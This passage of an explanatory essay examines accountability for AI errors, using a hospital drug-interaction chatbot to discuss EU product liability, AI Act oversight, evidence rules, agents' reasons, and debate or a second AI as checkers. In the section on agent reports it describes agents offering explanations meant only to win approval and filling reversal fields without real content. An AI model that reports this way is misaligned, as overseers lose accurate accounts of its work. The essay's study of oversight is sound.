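If the first checker finds 12 errors, the second finds 10 and they have 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14, so perhaps one remains. If they have only 4 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 18, which leaves about 12 undetected.

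The method assumes that the two pharmacists miss errors independently. If both rely on the same outdated reference book, they will miss the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. For the same reason, two auditors from one firm who follow the same checklist provide a much weaker check than they appear to.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace even a skilled auditor who finds too many problems. The outsiders who caught invented citations usually had a reason to look, such as winning a case. A regulator could let other outsiders check too by publishing the questions and answers from each audit, without patients' details. The next audit would then need new questions.

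### Suing over a defective chatbot

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Suppose the patient lives in the EU, the hospital launches its chatbot after that date, and the chatbot's wrong answer damages her heart.

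She would first need someone to sue. Under the directive, anyone who puts their own name on a product that someone else developed is also a manufacturer. A hospital that presents the chatbot as its own could therefore count as the manufacturer, though a public hospital might argue that it doesn't supply the chatbot commercially. If the model inside the chatbot is faulty, the company that built the model can be liable too. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves.

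She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. This would normally be very difficult with an opaque system, and the directive helps her in two ways. Once she has offered enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court can also presume part of what she would otherwise have to prove:

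- If the hospital fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- It also presumes one if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The hospital may rebut any of these presumptions. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the hospital's disposal. It is less clear what happens if the hospital never kept logs, which is a good reason for a separate duty to keep them.

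No contract term can exclude this liability, so a line telling patients to consult a doctor would not protect the hospital by itself. The line may still matter, because courts consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding how safe people could expect it to be. Courts may also reduce compensation if the patient was partly at fault. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect if it controlled that update. It can generally avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

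The biggest uncertainty is whether a false answer is a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the earlier rules, that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The hospital could argue that its chatbot also gave bad information. The patient could reply that the software is meant to answer questions, so it doesn't work if it answers wrongly. Her argument seems better, because the chatbot's defects produce the bad advice, whereas a newspaper prints what someone else wrote.

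The rules also leave out many losses. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is never used for work. They would not have helped the Air Canada passenger, who lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points to the same gap for AI agents and reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers with the losses from an AI agent.

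EU countries have until 9 December to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in June that many were slow to do so. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to cover other claims. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, with one Green member in favour.

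### Oversight before harm, evidence after it

Liability encourages checking only indirectly, but the EU's AI Act requires checking for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice their own tendency to rely too much on the outputs, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

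*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for the eight main categories of high-risk use, and until August 2028 for other high-risk systems. If the hospital's chatbot is covered, it will probably be as a medical device, so the later date would apply. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, so the patient has a right to know that she is talking to a machine. Knowing this doesn't tell her whether anyone has checked its answers.

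Being able to override an output is little help to someone who has no other source to compare it with. The Act comes closer to requiring a real check when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A hospital could sensibly copy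 this and have different people run and certify its chatbot.

In the United States, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to machine outputs that a party offers in court without an expert witness. An expert normally has to satisfy the judge that an opinion rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would hold machine outputs to the same standard, so a party could no longer avoid the test by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert. Outputs from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary's rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

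Under the proposal, a program's test record would only partly replace a responsible speaker, because someone must still show the judge that the record is good. The opposing lawyer could challenge the tests but could not cross-examine the program about the case at hand.

### Reasons that come back from an agent

These rules are mostly written for a person looking at a single output, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes that people can legitimately delegate to an agent only if they have authorised it and limited what it may do, can follow what it did and why, and can interrupt it or reverse its actions. A default setting would not count as authorisation, and a spending cap is one way to limit an agent. Mateescu adds that users must keep the skills they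 need to supervise. This condition is the hardest to test, but plausible. A pharmacist who has let an agent do every lookup for three years may be slower to notice a wrong one.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, examines what an agent should report back. He calls language cybernetic when it is used to get something done and epistemic when it is used to help someone understand how things are. A report is a problem when it looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. Suppose a programmer's agent reports that it found two conflicting versions of a file and kept the newer one. The programmer can't tell from that sentence whether it is an honest account or a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds that the older version relied on a part of the program that no longer exists, the programmer can check whether that is true.

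Lumbroso grades an agent's reasons as legible if another person can read them, contestable if they also state what would overturn them, and verifiable if someone can check them against what the agent actually does. The grade depends on the reader. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could verify that the app did what he wanted by trying each task, but he could only read and contest the reasons for its internal design. Likewise, a pharmacist could verify a chatbot's claim about how the body breaks down two drugs, while the patient could only read it and ask what would make it wrong.

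Lumbroso's main proposal is that every important decision should come with a statement of what would have reversed it. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given regardless of the content. His example is felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation and still comply with the guidelines, so they did not have to give written reasons for either choice. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso concedes that a duty to give reasons might not have reduced this gap, and people can invent reasons afterwards. But the state counted how often judges complied and did not require any record that would let an outsider examine these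 choices.

Lumbroso proposes a two-part test of whether an agent's stated reasons affect its choices. First, someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts whether the agent would choose differently if a particular fact changed. Then the tester gives the same model the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the new fact. Suppose that, according to the record, the agent chose one login method but would switch if security staff needed to cut off users immediately. The choice should change when the tester adds that requirement, and stay the same when the tester only changes the app's colours.

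The test is promising because it doesn't depend on believing the agent's account of its own thinking. But a record that predicts the agent's choices may still rest on false premises, so a chatbot could pass while reasoning consistently from a wrong drug table. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case. An audit of ten reversal conditions from his own projects found that all ten described the cost of reversing the decision, and none stated what would trigger a reversal. Evidently, agents will fill in the field without giving the required information unless somebody reads the records.

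In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise want agents to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. They also propose signed credentials that identify an agent's owner and model version, standard logs of messages between agents, and public records of corrected or withdrawn outputs. An interface might mark a claim from reviewed research differently from one an agent assembled from blog posts.

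These measures would help outsiders trace errors, but Marchal and colleagues acknowledge their drawbacks. Identity records could help someone spy on users. Long explanations tire readers, who may ignore them or trust the system more just because an explanation is there. It may be best to give the patient one line she can act on and to keep a fuller record that her pharmacist can open.

### Using one AI to check another

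If agents produce more than people can read, developers can use other AI systems to check it. One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a less knowledgeable judge. Each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and they can narrow a long dispute to a single step that the judge can check. The method works if it is harder to defend a falsehood than to refute one.

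Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using debaters who had read a story that the judges had not. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges could rely on more than the debaters' rhetoric.

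An AI judge is harder to evaluate when there is no text to settle which answer is right. Suppose a developer gives a model 50 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asks it to choose the better one in each pair. Nobody can look up the right answers, so the developer compares the model's choices with those of experts and finds that they agree on 29 pairs, or 58 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model may be no better than a coin toss. The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, because experts can disagree about such proposals. A good record at writing proofs would not reassure the developer much, because nothing can test a proposal the way a proof checker tests a proof.

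Checking answers about drug interactions is more like checking the story than checking the research proposals, because a checker can consult references. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 20 are wrong. A second AI system reviews them all, catches 16 of the errors and mistakenly flags 3 per cent of the correct answers. The pharmacist then has about 315 answers to read instead of 10,000. But four errors reach patients without a person reviewing them. Only about one flagged answer in 20 is wrong, so the pharmacist may also get used to dismissing the flags.

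The result would be worse if the second system had learned the same mistakes as the first, which could easily happen if both come from the same developer. Having the second system compare each answer with an interaction database is safer than asking it for another opinion. In either case, the hospital remains answerable for any errors that get through.

### Rebuilding the patient's chatbot

The hospital could go further and let the chatbot answer only what a pharmacist has already checked. Suppose an hour of a pharmacist's time costs $80 and, leaving aside patients with complications, 600 drug pairs account for nine-tenths of the 10,000 monthly questions. A pharmacist looks up each pair and writes an entry stating which patients it covers. At ten minutes a pair, this takes 100 hours and costs $8,000 to start with. The chatbot works out which pair a patient is asking about and gives her the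 entry. A simple program checks that the reply matches the entry and holds it back if it doesn't.

| Requirement | What the hospital does | Pharmacists' hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| A named party with the means to check | A senior pharmacist answers for the entries, rechecks them every year and can switch the chatbot off | 8 |
| A visible mark | Each reply gives the date of the check, the patients it covers and what would change the answer; the other 1,000 patients get a pharmacist on the phone, for six minutes each | 100 |
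| Challenge and correction | A pharmacist deals with 50 challenges, at 20 minutes each, and contacts everyone who received a wrong entry | 17 |
| A traceable record | The hospital keeps each question, reply, entry and software version; pharmacists from elsewhere audit 300 replies, at five minutes each | 25 |
| A loss on whoever could prevent it | The hospital compensates patients, and recovers the money from the provider if the software caused the error | 0 |

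The phone calls take up two-thirds of the time. The hospital could save most of that time by letting the chatbot answer unusual questions with a warning, but people seldom act on warnings. It is better to give patients who ask such questions a phone number and no answer. They will have to wait, and someone who asks at midnight may have to wait until morning or ring an emergency line.

The record costs little to store, but a leak could harm the people in it. The directive generally ends the right to compensation after ten years, so the hospital might keep 1.2 million conversations about people's medicines for that long. It could reduce the harm from a leak by storing names separately and limiting who can connect them with the conversations.

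The whole arrangement takes 150 hours a month and costs $12,000, compared with $80,000 if pharmacists answered every question by phone. If it prevents 18 of the 20 monthly errors, and one wrong answer in 50 leads to a heart problem as bad as losing $50,000, it prevents $18,000 worth of harm a month, which is more than it costs. It would break even if one wrong answer in 75 caused that much harm.

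The hospital may still refuse to pay for the new design, because a patient who never connects an arrhythmia with the chatbot will not sue. If claims covered only a fifth of the harm, the new design would save the hospital $3,600 a month and cost it $12,000. A regulator could correct this by charging for the errors that audits find, whether or not anyone has complained. On these figures, a wrong answer does $1,000 of harm on average, so the charge would be $1,000 for each wrong answer estimated from the audits. The hospital would then pay $20,000 a month in charges with the old chatbot and $2,000 with the new one.
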